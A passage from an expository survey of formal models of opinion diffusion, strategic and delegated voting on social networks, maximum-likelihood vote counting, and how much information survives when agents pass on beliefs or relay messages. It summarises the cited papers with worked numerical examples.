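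*Propositional Opinion Diffusion* (Grandi, Lorini and Perrussel, 2015) provides the general framework. An opinion is a list of yes-or-no answers, a constraint determines which lists are consistent, and each agent forms its new list by aggregating those of its neighbours. Copying the majority on each issue produces a consistent list when the constraint consists of rules that each involve at most two issues. In one of the paper's examples, residents consider a swimming pool and a tennis court, but there is no room for both. If most of an agent's neighbours wanted the pool and most wanted the court, at least one neighbour would have to want both, which the constraint forbids. In the hiring example, three majorities produce the contradiction (yes to p, yes to q and no to r), and no colleague belongs to all three.

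A theorem by List, which Botan extends to networks, shows how hard it is to avoid this problem in general. Suppose an update rule can handle any combination of consistent opinions, always produces consistent ones, adopts any opinion that all of an agent's neighbours share, and settles each issue using only the neighbours' opinions on that issue. If the issues are connected in sufficiently complex ways, each agent must then copy all of one particular neighbour's opinions. The hiring committee's issues are simple enough to allow another rule, under which a follower says yes only where all its neighbours do. The follower will then always be consistent, but in the example it would say no to everything.

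### When do opinions settle?

In these models, links can be one-way, and much depends on whether influence can travel in a loop. Grandi and colleagues prove that if the only loops are agents counting their own opinion, everyone settles after at most one round more than the length of the longest chain of influence. Agents who hear from nobody never change, those who hear only from them settle next, and so on down the network. This holds for majority rule and for any other rule whose result stays the same when one more neighbour adopts that result.

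With loops, opinions may circulate for ever, as when two agents copy each other and swap opinions every round. On a single issue, majority copying still settles if no two loops share an agent and every agent in a loop has an even number of neighbours. Such an agent has one neighbour inside the loop and an odd number outside it. Once the outside neighbours have settled, most of them hold the same opinion. If the agent ever adopts that opinion, the neighbour inside the loop can at most produce a tie, and agents don't change their opinions in a tie. However, there is no quick way to recognise every network that settles. *Convergence of Opinion Diffusion is PSPACE-complete* (2019) proves that checking whether a network settles is as hard as the worst cases of Bayesian reasoning in groups.

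The opinions that agents settle on may not faithfully reflect the opinions they came from. Grandi and colleagues incorrectly state that, on a network without loops or ties, each agent's final answer is always a weighted majority of the answers of the agents who hear from nobody, with weights given by a formula. Suppose nine agents hear from nobody and form three groups, which answer yes-yes-no, yes-yes-no and no-no-no. Three intermediate agents each adopt the majority answer of one group, and a final agent adopts the majority answer of those three, which is yes. The formula gives the nine agents equal weight, so it predicts no, the answer that five of them gave.

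### Two ways to keep opinions consistent

One solution restricts how the original opinions may differ. Suppose the agents can stand in a line so that, on every issue, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. The three colleagues could do this if colleague 3 said no to everything. With an odd number of neighbours, the majority's answers are then the same as those of the person in the middle, here colleague 2, so they must be consistent. Botan proves that if the agents who hear from nobody can line up in this way, and the network has no loops or ties, everyone ends up consistent. The agents can still line up by their final opinions, so a majority vote on those opinions is consistent too.

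Another solution allows any consistent opinions at the start, but agents may revise only one issue at a time, and only if the result is consistent. With the colleagues in the table, a follower who starts with no, no, no can accept p or q but not both. It ends with yes, no, no or no, yes, no, depending on which issue it considers first. A follower who starts with yes, yes, yes cannot reject r alone without contradicting itself, so it continues to favour the candidate. Two followers with the same neighbours can therefore disagree permanently.

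Revising one issue at a time can even keep an agent from adopting a consistent opinion that all its neighbours share. If all three colleagues said yes to everything, a follower who started with no, no, no would accept p or q and then get stuck, because accepting either remaining issue alone would break the hiring rule. Botan calls a constraint "open" if an agent can always move from one consistent opinion to another by changing only the issues on which they differ, one at a time, and staying consistent throughout. The hiring rule would be open if it required only that anyone who accepts p and q also accept r. The follower could then accept p, r and q in that order.

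If the order of revision affects the result, an agent who knows the order can gain by lying. In Botan's example, anyone who accepts p must give the same answer on q and r. A follower starts by rejecting all three and reconsiders p, q and r in that order. Its three neighbours' true opinions are yes-yes-yes, no-yes-yes and yes-no-no. If they are honest, the follower accepts p and then cannot change q or r. If the first neighbour pretends to reject p, the follower keeps rejecting p and then accepts q and r, so it agrees with that neighbour's true opinion on two issues instead of one.

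### Rankings

A ranking is also a set of linked judgements. Each pair of options is an issue, and an agent who prefers a to b and b to c must also prefer a to c. With three or more options, the issues are complex enough for List's theorem to apply. Brill, Elkind and colleagues, in *Pairwise Diffusion of Preference Rankings in Social Networks*, avoid inconsistency by having an agent pick two options that are adjacent in its ranking and swap them if most of its neighbours prefer them the other way round. The result is always another ranking. If the majority's comparisons also form a ranking, the agent can reach it through such swaps, because two different rankings always disagree about some pair that is adjacent in the first.

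The majority's comparisons may not form a ranking, though. Suppose a follower's three neighbours rank the options abc, bca and cab, from best to worst. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. If the follower starts with acb, there are two possible outcomes:

- If it considers a and c first, it moves to cab. It still disagrees with the majority about b and c, but they are no longer adjacent, so it stops there.
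- If it considers b and c first, it moves to abc. It still disagrees about a and c, but these are now separated by b.

Each outcome is equally likely if the follower picks pairs at random. If all four agents then vote for their favourite, the follower has the deciding vote, so whether c or a wins depends on the order in which the follower considered the pairs.

This order dependence disappears if the third neighbour ranks the options cba instead of cab. Most neighbours then prefer b to c, c to a and b to a, so the follower ends at bca whichever pair it considers first. The three neighbours' rankings are now single-peaked, meaning one can arrange the options on a line so that, of any three, nobody ranks the middle one last. Here b is in the middle. Political opinions are single-peaked if, for instance, everybody sees the same left-right spectrum and prefers parties closer to their own position.

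Brill and colleagues prove that single-peaked rankings spread through any network without loops or ties. If the agents who hear from nobody have rankings that are single-peaked along the same line, all final rankings are too, whatever the other agents thought at first. The order of revisions does not affect the result. When rankings are single-peaked along the same line, majority comparisons between options never form a cycle, so the group can safely vote on pairs of options afterwards. This partly supports the claim of some theorists of deliberative democracy that discussion makes disagreements easier to resolve by voting. But in this model, discussion only spreads a way of seeing the options that the agents who hear from nobody must already share.

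If everyone prefers a to b at the start, no agent ever has a reason to swap them, so diffusion preserves unanimous preferences. On a ring where each agent hears only from the one before it, all agents have the same ranking when the process stops. Brill and colleagues show that, with three options, this can be any ranking that respects the group's unanimous preferences, including one that nobody held. For example, suppose agent 1 ranks the options abc, agent 2 cab and agent 3 bca, and agent 2 hears from 1, 3 from 2, and 1 from 3. Agent 1 can move to bac and then to bca. Agent 3 can then move to cba, followed by agent 1 and finally agent 2, so all three end up with a ranking that none of them started with.

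The process always stops on networks without loops. It also stops if everyone hears everyone else and agents revise one at a time. To prove that one-at-a-time revision eventually stops on other networks when there are three or more options, Brill and colleagues had to assume that the majority view among each agent's neighbours always forms a ranking.

*Majority-based Preference Diffusion on Social Networks* (Zehmakan, 2024) removes this condition for networks where all links run both ways. As with majority dynamics, the proof uses a count of disagreements between neighbours, here over every link and every pair of options. Each swap reduces the count by at least one, so with 5,000 links and four options (six pairs), there can be at most 30,000 swaps.

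Zehmakan also asked how many agents it takes to guarantee that everyone ends up ranking a particular option first. With three or more options, it takes at least √n of the n agents. On some networks √n are enough, so 100 well-placed agents can determine the first choice of all 10,000. Well-connected networks such as expanders are much harder to control, and if every agent is linked to every other, it takes about half of them.

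The voter model works for whole rankings much as it does for single opinions. Zehmakan shows that the agents always end up agreeing on a ranking that one of them held at the start, and a ranking is again more likely to win if its supporters are well connected. Agents who copy a whole ranking also stay consistent, as List's theorem would suggest.

### Voting for the lesser evil

People may also change how they vote without changing what they want. In a plurality election, where the candidate with the most votes wins, a voter whose favourite has no chance may do better by voting for their second choice. To decide, the voter has to guess how others will vote, and can base that guess on information from a social network.

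Tsang and Larson (2016), in *The Echo Chamber*, model voters who see only their neighbours' current voting plans and assume that these are typical of the whole electorate. If there are m candidates and s of a voter's d neighbours support one of them, the voter assumes that anyone else will support that candidate with probability (s + 1)/(d + m). If eight neighbours split five, three and none between three candidates, the probabilities are 6/11, 4/11 and 1/11. The voter then works out which ties for first place are likely and chooses the vote with the highest expected benefit. All voters start out planning to vote for their favourite and revise their plans over several rounds.

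Tsang and Larson gave 169 simulated voters and the candidates random positions on a scale from 0 to 100. A voter's dissatisfaction was the squared distance between their own position and the winner's. With four candidates, about 27 per cent of voters on random networks, and 24 per cent on networks with hubs, ended up voting for someone other than their favourite. Honest voting produced more total dissatisfaction than strategic voting, on average 1.23 times as much on random networks and 1.21 times as much on networks with hubs.

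Voters who saw more of the electorate voted strategically more often, up to a limit. Both the limit and the benefit were smaller when voters tended to be linked to others with similar positions. These voters overestimated their favourite's chances because they were surrounded by allies, so they saw no need to compromise. Tsang and Larson suggest that such echo chambers may explain why strategic voting is fairly rare in real elections.

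Every simulation settled within ten rounds, but Tsang and Larson also construct a network that never settles. In it, one group of ten voters prefers A, then B, then C, and sees ten loyal supporters of B and a second group of ten voters. The second group prefers C, then A, then B, and sees the first group and ten loyal supporters of A. Initially, the first group plans to vote for A and the second for C. The first group sees B and C tied and switches to B. The second group then sees A and B tied and switches to A. The first group now sees A and B tied and returns to A. The second group then sees no contest and returns to C, and the cycle repeats.

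### Choosing the winner by adding links

Neighbours' plans are useful evidence if they are a fair sample of the electorate, but someone who controls the network can make the sample misleading. Sina, Hazon and colleagues, in *Adapting the Social Network to Affect Elections*, consider voters who know the result of an opinion poll and their neighbours' plans from the previous round. Each voter adds their neighbours' planned votes to the poll result, and switches only if a single vote would elect someone they prefer on those totals. Before the election, an organiser who knows everybody's preferences may introduce voters to one another.

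Suppose a voter likes a best, then w, then b. Between the poll and the voter's neighbours, the voter counts 13 votes for a, 11 for b and 7 for w. The organiser wants w to win, and introduces the voter to five supporters of b and nine of w. The voter now counts 16 votes each for b and w. If b wins ties, a vote for w appears to decide the election and a vote for a appears useless, so the voter switches to w. The organiser misleads the voter only by selecting whom to introduce, since all the voting plans the voter hears about are real.

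Sina and colleagues prove that an organiser can make almost any candidate win in this way. With five candidates, the organiser needs only slightly more than a fifth of voters not to rank the chosen candidate last, provided that each candidate has some initial supporters and few voters have very many links. The organiser persuades that fifth to support the chosen candidate and splits the other voters evenly among the other four candidates, who each get slightly less than a fifth. A candidate whom almost 80 per cent of voters like least can therefore win. Under stricter conditions, this works even if the organiser doesn't know the poll result in advance. But added links cannot make people vote for the candidate they like least. They also have no effect if everyone has the same favourite, because nobody then sees a close race.

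To see how many links this might take in practice, Sina and colleagues simulated elections on parts of the Facebook network, with 25,000 to 100,000 voters, three to ten candidates and a poll of 500 people. They used a method meant to add as few links as possible, and averaged each result over 1,000 runs. With 100,000 voters, 366,938 existing links and five candidates, making the runner-up win required 3,912 new links when preferences were random, an increase of about 1 per cent. When preferences came from a survey in which 5,000 people ranked types of sushi, it took 10,973 new links, or about 3 per cent.

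The first figure is less alarming than it looks, because with random preferences the leader of such a large election is typically only about a hundred votes ahead. The voters are also easy to mislead, since they give a new acquaintance's plan as much weight as a randomly polled person's and don't consider why the two of them were introduced. Real voters might be more suspicious, but Sina and colleagues note that social media companies already try to learn users' preferences and suggest new friends to them.

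### Predicting a poll in which friends copy one another

An organiser may also be able to choose the winner by deciding who votes when. *Possible and Necessary Winner Problem in Social Polls* (Gaspers, Naroditskiy and colleagues, 2013) studies online polls in which people vote one at a time and can see how their friends have voted. Each voter has a favourite and some other acceptable candidates. If more than half of the friends who have already voted chose the same acceptable candidate, the voter does too, and otherwise votes for the favourite. Suppose the only voters are two friends who find both a and b acceptable, but one prefers a and the other b. The second to vote will copy the first, so the first voter's favourite wins by two votes to none.

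A candidate is a possible winner if some voting order makes them win or tie for first place, and a necessary winner if every order does. Gaspers and colleagues found that how hard it is to identify these candidates depends on the network and the number of candidates. Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree, and "tree-like" networks here are those with bounded treewidth.

| Number of candidates | Network | Possible winner? | Necessary winner? |
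|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Tree-like | fast method | fast method |
| Fixed | Any | NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Grows with the number of voters | Tree-like | NP-complete | fast method |

No known method solves NP-complete or co-NP-complete problems quickly. Finding possible winners is hard when the number of candidates grows, even if the network consists only of separate pairs of friends. Madathil, Misra and More (2024), in *Opinion Diffusion on Society Graphs Based on Approval Ballots*, report similar hardness for separate chains of friends and for trees in which any two people are within a fixed number of steps of each other. These results offer little protection against a dishonest organiser, because they concern the hardest cases and the organiser needs only one order that works.

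## How should votes be counted when the voters have influenced one another?

Whoever counts the votes may know who talked to whom, and can sometimes use that knowledge to do better than majority rule. Suppose thirteen voters, each independently right with probability 0.6 before talking, sit at one table of seven and two tables of three, and everyone adopts the majority view at their table. The large table votes for A and both small ones vote for B. A wins by seven votes to six, but B is correct with probability 0.58. The large table is right with probability 0.71, so its vote favours A by odds of 2.45 to one. Each small table's vote favours B by only 1.84 to one, but together they favour B by 3.39 to one.

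This calculation is an example of maximum likelihood voting, which chooses the answer that makes the observed votes most probable. If both answers were equally plausible before the vote, the chosen answer is also the one more likely to be correct. When voters are independent and equally accurate, the chosen answer is the majority's. When independent voters differ in accuracy, each vote should be weighted by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right, so someone who is right 90 per cent of the time counts as much as 5.4 people who are right 60 per cent of the time. Once voters have influenced one another, the value of a vote depends on how that influence worked.

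### An argument for ignoring the network

Conitzer (2012), in *Should social network structure be taken into account in elections?*, argued for ignoring the network altogether and giving each person one vote. Let c be the correct answer, A_v the vote of voter v, and A_N(v) the votes of v's neighbours. Conitzer assumes that the probability of a set of votes is a product over all voters, in which each voter contributes two factors:

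P(votes | c) = Π g_v(A_v | c) · h_v(A_v, A_N(v)).

The factor g describes the voter's own tendency to choose the correct answer. The factor h describes the pull of the neighbours, and might be larger when friends agree. To choose between A and B, one compares the probability of the same votes under each answer. Since h depends only on the votes, it has the same value in both cases and cancels:

P(votes | A) / P(votes | B) = Π g_v(A_v | A) / g_v(A_v | B).

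If g is the same for all voters, the option with more votes wins, whatever the network looks like.

The crucial assumption is that h does not depend on c, so friends are drawn towards agreement equally strongly whether they agree on the truth or on an error. If three friends each have a g of 0.6 for the correct answer and ties so strong that they always vote alike, their shared vote is right with probability 0.6³/(0.6³ + 0.4³), or 0.77, the same as if three independent voters had agreed. If two of them copied the third instead, the shared vote would be right with probability 0.6. Copying also fits the formula, but only if the copiers' g is the same whichever answer is correct. Their votes then drop out and only the third friend's vote counts, so votes can deserve different weights even when the network terms cancel.

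### One verdict for each conversation

Conitzer later advised taking this conclusion "with a grain of salt" and proposed a model in which the network does matter. In the independent conversations model, from *The Maximum Likelihood Approach to Voting on Social Networks* (2013), each link represents a conversation that favours the correct option with probability p > 1/2, independently of the others. Every voter has an odd number of links and votes for the option that most of their conversations favoured. Whoever counts the votes sees the network but not the conversations, so they must add up the probabilities of all the conversation outcomes that would have produced those votes.

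In simple networks, the outcome of each conversation can be inferred from the votes. Suppose four separate pairs of friends all vote for A, while a central voter and five people linked only to the centre all vote for B. A leads by eight votes to six. But each pair had only one conversation, so four conversations favoured A and five favoured B. If each conversation independently favours the correct alternative with probability p = 0.6, B is 1.5 times as likely as A to be correct.

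In Conitzer's example, the vote is tied. Eight voters, in two separate cliques of four, all choose A. Another eight, in a ring where each voter is also linked to the one opposite, all choose B. Every voter has three links, and each group of eight has twelve in total. A group is unanimous exactly when none of its members had more than one conversation that favored the other alternative. The number of ways this can happen depends on how many of the group's conversations favored that alternative.

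| Contrary conversations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cliques | 1 | 12 | 42 | 36 | 9 |
| Wheel | 1 | 12 | 42 | 44 | 7 |

Multiplying each entry by the probability of such an outcome, and adding up, gives the probability of the observed votes under each answer.

| Link accuracy p | If A (cliques) is correct | If B (wheel) is correct | More likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
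| 0.6 | 4.36 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.31 × 10⁻⁴ | A |
| 0.9 | 6.68 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.31 × 10⁻⁸ | B |

At p = 0.9, either group would be unanimous about 82 per cent of the time if its option were correct, so the choice depends on which group is more likely to be unanimously wrong. For that to happen, at least eight of a group's twelve conversations must be wrong. Each further wrong conversation makes an outcome nine times less probable, so outcomes with exactly eight contribute most. Nine such outcomes make the cliques unanimously wrong, compared with seven for the wheel. The cliques are therefore more likely to be unanimously wrong, and B is the better choice.

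At p = 0.6, each additional wrong conversation divides an outcome's probability by only 1.5, so outcomes with nine or ten wrong conversations also matter. The better choice is roughly the option that more conversations supported. Averaged over all the ways in the table, 2.40 conversations went against the cliques' vote and 2.42 against the wheel's, which gives A a tiny advantage.

The better choice changes from A to B at an accuracy just above 0.75. A measure based on position alone, such as a voter's number of links, gives the same ranking at every accuracy, so it cannot determine whose votes should count for more. The choice makes little difference in this example, though, since A is correct with probability 50.3 per cent at p = 0.6, and B with probability 52.2 per cent at p = 0.9.

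Counting the possible conversations becomes impractical as networks grow. Conitzer proves that computing the probability of a set of votes is #P-hard, which means that a fast method would also count the solutions to every problem in NP. The proof uses another #P-hard problem, which is to count the ways of pairing off two equally large sets of points so that every pair is linked. Conitzer turns the points into voters and adds other voters with one link each, whose votes show how their only conversation went. Given the votes, each voter in the first set must have had at least one conversation along the original links that favoured option 1, and each voter in the second set at most one. Each combination of conversation outcomes that could produce the votes then corresponds to one complete pairing. All these combinations are equally probable, so the probability of the votes is proportional to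 the number of pairings.

In these networks, however, the number of pairings is the same under both answers, so it cancels in a comparison. The theorem shows that the probabilities are hard to compute, but it leaves open whether the better answer is hard to find.

A fast method solves the related task of finding the single most probable combination of an answer and a set of conversation outcomes, even if some links are more accurate than others. It may give a different answer because it ignores how many other explanations there are. In the tied example, the best explanation under either answer has eight wrong conversations, so this method cannot choose between A and B at any accuracy.

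### Rules for an unknown network

The people counting the votes often don't know the network. Procaccia and colleagues looked for voting rules that are accurate in the limit on any network, where accuracy now means finding the correct ranking of several options. In their model, each option has a true quality, and each conversation produces an independent, normally distributed estimate of every option's quality. Each voter ranks the options by a weighted average of the estimates from their own conversations.

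Some rules follow pairwise majorities, meaning that if the majority's comparisons between pairs of options form a ranking, the rule returns that ranking. Examples are Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the voters' pairwise comparisons; Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat; and ranked pairs, which accepts the largest majorities first and skips any that would create a cycle. Procaccia and colleagues prove that all such rules are accurate in the limit on any network, as long as the noise is bounded and voters with many links don't rely too heavily on a few of those links.

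The proof treats voters with few links differently from voters with many. A voter with few links shares conversations with only a few others, so the errors of such voters largely cancel in a big group. A voter with many links has averaged so many independent estimates that their ranking is almost certainly correct, and correlation between such votes then does no harm.

If all estimates are equally noisy, positional rules that give strictly more points for each higher place, such as the Borda count, are also accurate in the limit. So is the modal ranking rule, which picks the most frequent ranking. Both kinds of rule can fail when conversations reveal the quality of some options more reliably than that of others. In one of Procaccia and colleagues' examples, options a, b and c have true qualities of 9, 7 and 3, and the estimates have standard deviations of 17, 2 and 1. Many voters are linked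 only to one central voter, so each ranks the options after a single conversation. About 55 per cent of them rank a above b, 64 per cent rank a above c, and 96 per cent rank b above c, so pairwise majorities give the correct ranking. But estimates of a are so noisy that a often comes last, while b almost never does. With two points for first place and one for second, b averages 1.42 points and a only 1.18, so the Borda count puts b first even when many people vote.

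Plurality can fail even with equal noise. Suppose all voters but one form a large clique, and the outsider is linked to just one member. Almost all the clique members will rank the options correctly as a, b, c. If the outsider ranks c first, c gets one first place and b gets none, so plurality puts c above b.

These guarantees assume that conversations are independent, even when the same person takes part in several. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that it may be more natural to assume that opinions start with the voters. After one round of majority dynamics on a star, for example, almost all the votes repeat the centre's first opinion, so no reasonable rule that treats voters alike is accurate in the limit. Someone who knows the network can instead follow the centre's vote, which now reflects the initial majority.

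### When agreement between friends is evidence

In *Inferring True Voting Outcomes in Homophilic Social Networks*, Doucette, Tsang and colleagues also object to independent conversations, because they would let a voter express opposite opinions to two friends. They return to Conitzer's earlier formula but let h depend on which answer is correct. In their "correct conversation" model, linked voters are more likely to agree on the correct answer than on a wrong one, perhaps because there are better arguments for it. A link between two supporters of the same option is therefore evidence for that option, while links between voters who disagree cancel out.

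An option that leads in both votes and links between its supporters is the more likely answer. If the two counts favour different options, Doucette and colleagues ask which lead is more likely to be due to chance. Suppose A leads by five votes to four, but there are six links between supporters of B and only two between supporters of A. Their method favours B by about six to one, because a one-vote lead could easily arise by chance.

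Counting links helps only if supporters of the correct answer are more tightly connected than one would expect from their numbers. Doucette and colleagues show that in a large group, counting links is no more accurate than counting votes if voters are equally likely to be linked whatever they end up believing.

They tested the method on simulated networks of 40 voters, at most half of whom started out right. Wrong voters became more likely to switch as more of their neighbours were right, while right voters switched with a constant, low probability. The method was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than a plain majority vote on random networks and up to 24 points more accurate on networks with hubs. On strongly hierarchical networks, where newcomers listen to established members but not the reverse, it gained at most 3 points and often did worse, by as much as 12 points.

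On a real network of workers in a Zambian tailor's shop, the gain reached 37 points. But the opinions in this test were also simulated, using a process that favours the truth. The results therefore show that the method works when its central assumption holds, but they don't show whether real conversations satisfy it. If friends are more likely to agree on a popular error, counting their links would make the outcome worse.

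### Letting voters delegate

Under liquid democracy, voters decide whose votes count for more. Each person either votes or passes their vote to someone else, who may pass it on again. The German Pirate Party adopted a platform for this in 2010, and one linguistics professor received so many delegated votes that, according to Der Spiegel, his "vote was like a decree".

Delegation can give more weight to people who know more, but it also leaves fewer independent opinions. *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting* points out that voters should delegate sparingly even if they correctly identify the experts. Suppose one expert is right with probability 0.8 and ten other voters are each right with probability 0.6. If nobody delegates, the majority is right with probability 0.794. This probability is 0.800 if all ten delegate to the expert, but 0.823 if only two do.

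In *Liquid Democracy: An Algorithmic Perspective*, Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018) asked whether voters on a network can delegate safely without central coordination. They made the favourable assumption that people delegate only to neighbours who are more accurate than themselves by some margin. A "local mechanism" is a rule that lets voters decide whether to delegate, and to whom, using only their list of neighbours and which of them qualify. Kahng and colleagues proved that no local mechanism can meet two modest requirements together. The first is to do no harm, meaning that any loss compared with direct voting shrinks to zero as the group grows. The second is to bring a lasting gain on at least some large networks.

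Delegating votes can make a group less accurate. In a star network where the centre is right with probability 4/5 and everyone else with probability 2/3, a large group that votes directly is almost certainly right. If everyone delegates to the centre, the group is right with probability only 4/5.

Forbidding delegation when only one neighbour qualifies does not stop delegation from doing harm. Any mechanism that ever improves on direct voting must make voters delegate in some situation, such as when k of their m neighbours qualify. Kahng and colleagues construct a network in which many voters are in this situation and share the same k qualified neighbours. They add many voters without links and set everyone's accuracy so that direct voting almost always succeeds, but only by a narrow margin. If the k qualified neighbours are all wrong, the delegated votes are enough to make the group wrong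 too. With three such neighbours who are each right 80 per cent of the time, the chance of this is only 0.8 per cent, but it does not shrink as the group grows.

A central coordinator can avoid the problem by limiting how many votes any one person may receive. Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*, argue that such limits may be unnecessary. They prove that delegation does no harm in large groups if two conditions hold with probability approaching one:

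- The largest number of votes that anyone casts grows more slowly than the group.
- Delegation raises the average accuracy, weighted by the number of votes each person casts, by at least a fixed amount.

The first condition is essentially Golub and Jackson's condition for DeGroot averaging. It ensures that the share of correct votes settles near the weighted average accuracy. Delegation brings a large gain if it raises this average from below one half to above it, because direct voting would almost certainly have failed.

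Halpern and colleagues show that several patterns of delegation meet both conditions. In one, each voter delegates with a fixed probability below one to a randomly chosen person who is more accurate. In another, less accurate voters are more likely to delegate, but they choose a delegate at random, regardless of accuracy. Average accuracy rises because those who keep their votes tend to be more accurate, and the largest number of votes anyone casts grows only logarithmically with the group's size.

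This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because Halpern and colleagues replace the fixed network with one where anyone may delegate to anyone else. Their voters choose delegates at random, with probabilities that depend only on accuracy, so nobody attracts votes through fame alone. The case of the Pirate Party's professor suggests that real delegation can be much more concentrated.

Accuracy may also change after people have delegated. Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, consider voters who choose delegates before seeing a public report that may inform some people and mislead others. They prove that delegating to people with higher average accuracy can do harm in this setting. For instance, suppose 90 per cent of a large group are right with probability 0.6 whatever the report says. The rest are right with probability 0.95 after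 a good report and 0.3 after a misleading one. If good and misleading reports are equally likely, the smaller group's average accuracy is 0.625, so its members look like better delegates. Without delegation, the majority is almost certainly right after either report. If everyone in the larger group delegates to the smaller one, the majority is almost certainly wrong after a misleading report, even if the delegated votes are spread evenly.

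Gilbert and colleagues' most cautious remedy is for voters to delegate only to people who are more accurate than themselves after both good and misleading reports. This keeps the guarantees that hold when accuracy is fixed, but if the people who do best after a good report do worst after a misleading one, voters may have hardly anyone to delegate to.

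## What is lost when agents pass on only part of what they know?

Whoever counts votes has to infer the evidence behind them, but agents who talk to one another can send more than a vote. Suppose an agent has seen ten independent signals about whether A or B is correct, each right with probability 0.6, and seven of them favour A. It could send any of these messages:

| Message | Example | What it leaves out |
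|---|---|---|
| An action | "A" | how strongly the evidence favours A |
| A degree of belief | "84 per cent for A" | how much evidence there is (four signals to none would give the same figure) |
| A summary | "seven signals for A, three for B" | which signals these are |
| The evidence | the ten signals themselves | whether the receiver already has some of them from someone else |
| The evidence with its source | the ten signals and who observed each | nothing that matters here |

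An omission matters only if the receiver needs the missing information. Suppose the receiver has two signals for B. If the sender has not seen them, the sender's stated belief, odds of about 5.1 to one for A, is enough. The receiver divides these odds by 1.5 for each of its own signals and gets 2.25 to one, just as if it had seen all twelve signals. The receiver could not do this calculation from the sender's action alone, which is why cascades can start when agents see only one another's choices. But if the receiver's two signals are among the sender's three for B, the correct odds are still 5.1 to one, and the receiver can learn this only from a message that identifies the signals.

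Later agents cannot restore what an earlier message left out. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) states the relevant theorem in terms of mutual information, the average amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a relayer has no evidence of its own, the message it sends cannot have more mutual information with the truth than the message it received, because anyone with the original message could produce the relayed version by imitating the relayer. The theorem assumes that receivers can work out everything a message implies. Where that is impractical, a relayer that does some of the reasoning can still help a great deal, even though it adds no information.

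### Agreement without pooling

Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private and want to know whether the two coins match. Whatever Alice sees, Bob's coin has an even chance of matching hers, so she reports a probability of 1/2. Bob does the same. Each could have predicted the other's report, so neither learns anything from it, however often they repeat the exchange. They agree on the probability, but if either had said "heads" or "tails" instead, the other would have known whether the coins matched.

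Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that two rational agents always end up agreeing if they have the same prior beliefs, can each make only finitely many different observations, and take turns stating their current beliefs. But as the coin example shows, the belief they agree on may differ from the one they would reach by sharing their evidence.

Stating beliefs can nevertheless convey a lot, even when the beliefs don't change. Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 9 at random, and Alice and Bob want to know whether it is 3 or 4. Alice learns whether it is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and Bob learns whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is 9. The number is 1. Alice says the probability is 1/3, Bob says 1/2, Alice says 1/3 again, and Bob now agrees with her. Alice's first statement rules out 7, 8 and 9. Bob's rules out 5 and 6, because he would have said 0 for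 those numbers. If the number were 4, Alice would now be certain of it, so by repeating 1/3 she rules out 4 as well. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that two agents can repeat the same conflicting beliefs for any number of rounds before they suddenly agree.

Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that two such agents can, with high probability, bring their beliefs within ε of each other by exchanging about 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. Each agent just has to say whether its belief is well above, well below or close to that of an outsider who has heard only the conversation.

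Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also found that cases like the matching coins are rare. If the probabilities in a problem are picked at random, then with probability one the agents reach the pooled answer in a single step. For example, suppose Alice's coin lands heads with probability 0.51 and Bob's with probability 0.52. Alice now says 0.52 if she sees heads and 0.48 if she sees tails, so her stated belief reveals her coin. However, this works only if she reports the exact figure and Bob knows how to decode it. If she rounds to the nearest ten per cent, she says 50 per cent either way, and Bob learns nothing about her coin.

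Kong and Schoenebeck prove that agreement does imply pooling if the agents' signals are independent given the correct answer, as those of Condorcet's voters are. Such signals are substitutes, meaning that each adds no more information when combined with the others than it does alone. So if no agent's private evidence would add more than ε bits to what the conversation has already revealed, the evidence of all n agents together would add at most nε bits. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, reach the same conclusion for two agents under a related condition and for many measures of error.

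The coins, by contrast, are complements. Learning Bob's coin doesn't help someone who knows neither coin, but it settles the question for someone who knows Alice's. Agents with such evidence have to exchange the underlying facts. A similar danger arises in a hidden profile, a task in which the facts everyone knows point to a wrong option and the facts known to only one person reveal the right one. Everybody may name the same wrong option before anyone has mentioned a fact.

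### Messages that change on the way

Exchanging facts helps only if they arrive intact. Suppose a chain of agents relays a yes-or-no message, and each step flips it with probability 0.05. If the message is right with probability a before a step, it is right with probability 0.95a + 0.05(1 − a) afterwards. Its margin over one half therefore shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at every step. A message that starts out correct is right after t steps with probability

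(1 + 0.9ᵗ)/2.

After ten steps this is about 67 per cent. A message that settled the question at the start carries 0.71 bits of mutual information after one step and 0.09 bits after ten.

A receiver can compensate for long chains by listening to many of them. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2018), in *Learning through the Grapevine*, consider n separate chains of T steps, each starting from an independent source. A message survives each step with probability p and otherwise disappears. If it survives, it may mutate from 0 to 1 with probability μ₀₁ or from 1 to 0 with probability μ₁₀. Let M = 1 − μ₀₁ − μ₁₀, which is 0.9 in the example. As the chains get longer, a receiver who knows these rates finds the truth with probability approaching one if n grows faster than

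1/(pᵀ · M²ᵀ),

and learns nothing if n grows more slowly. The formula reflects sampling error. The truth shifts the expected share of yes-messages by Mᵀ, while the actual share among n messages fluctuates by about 1/√n, so n has to be well above 1/M²ᵀ for the shift to show. Dividing by pᵀ allows for the messages that disappear.

| Steps | Chance that a single message is right | Threshold for the number of chains if no messages disappear |
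|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 67% | 8 |
| 20 | 56% | 68 |
| 50 | 50.3% | 38,000 |

If one message in ten also disappears at each step, the threshold at fifty steps rises to about 7.3 million.

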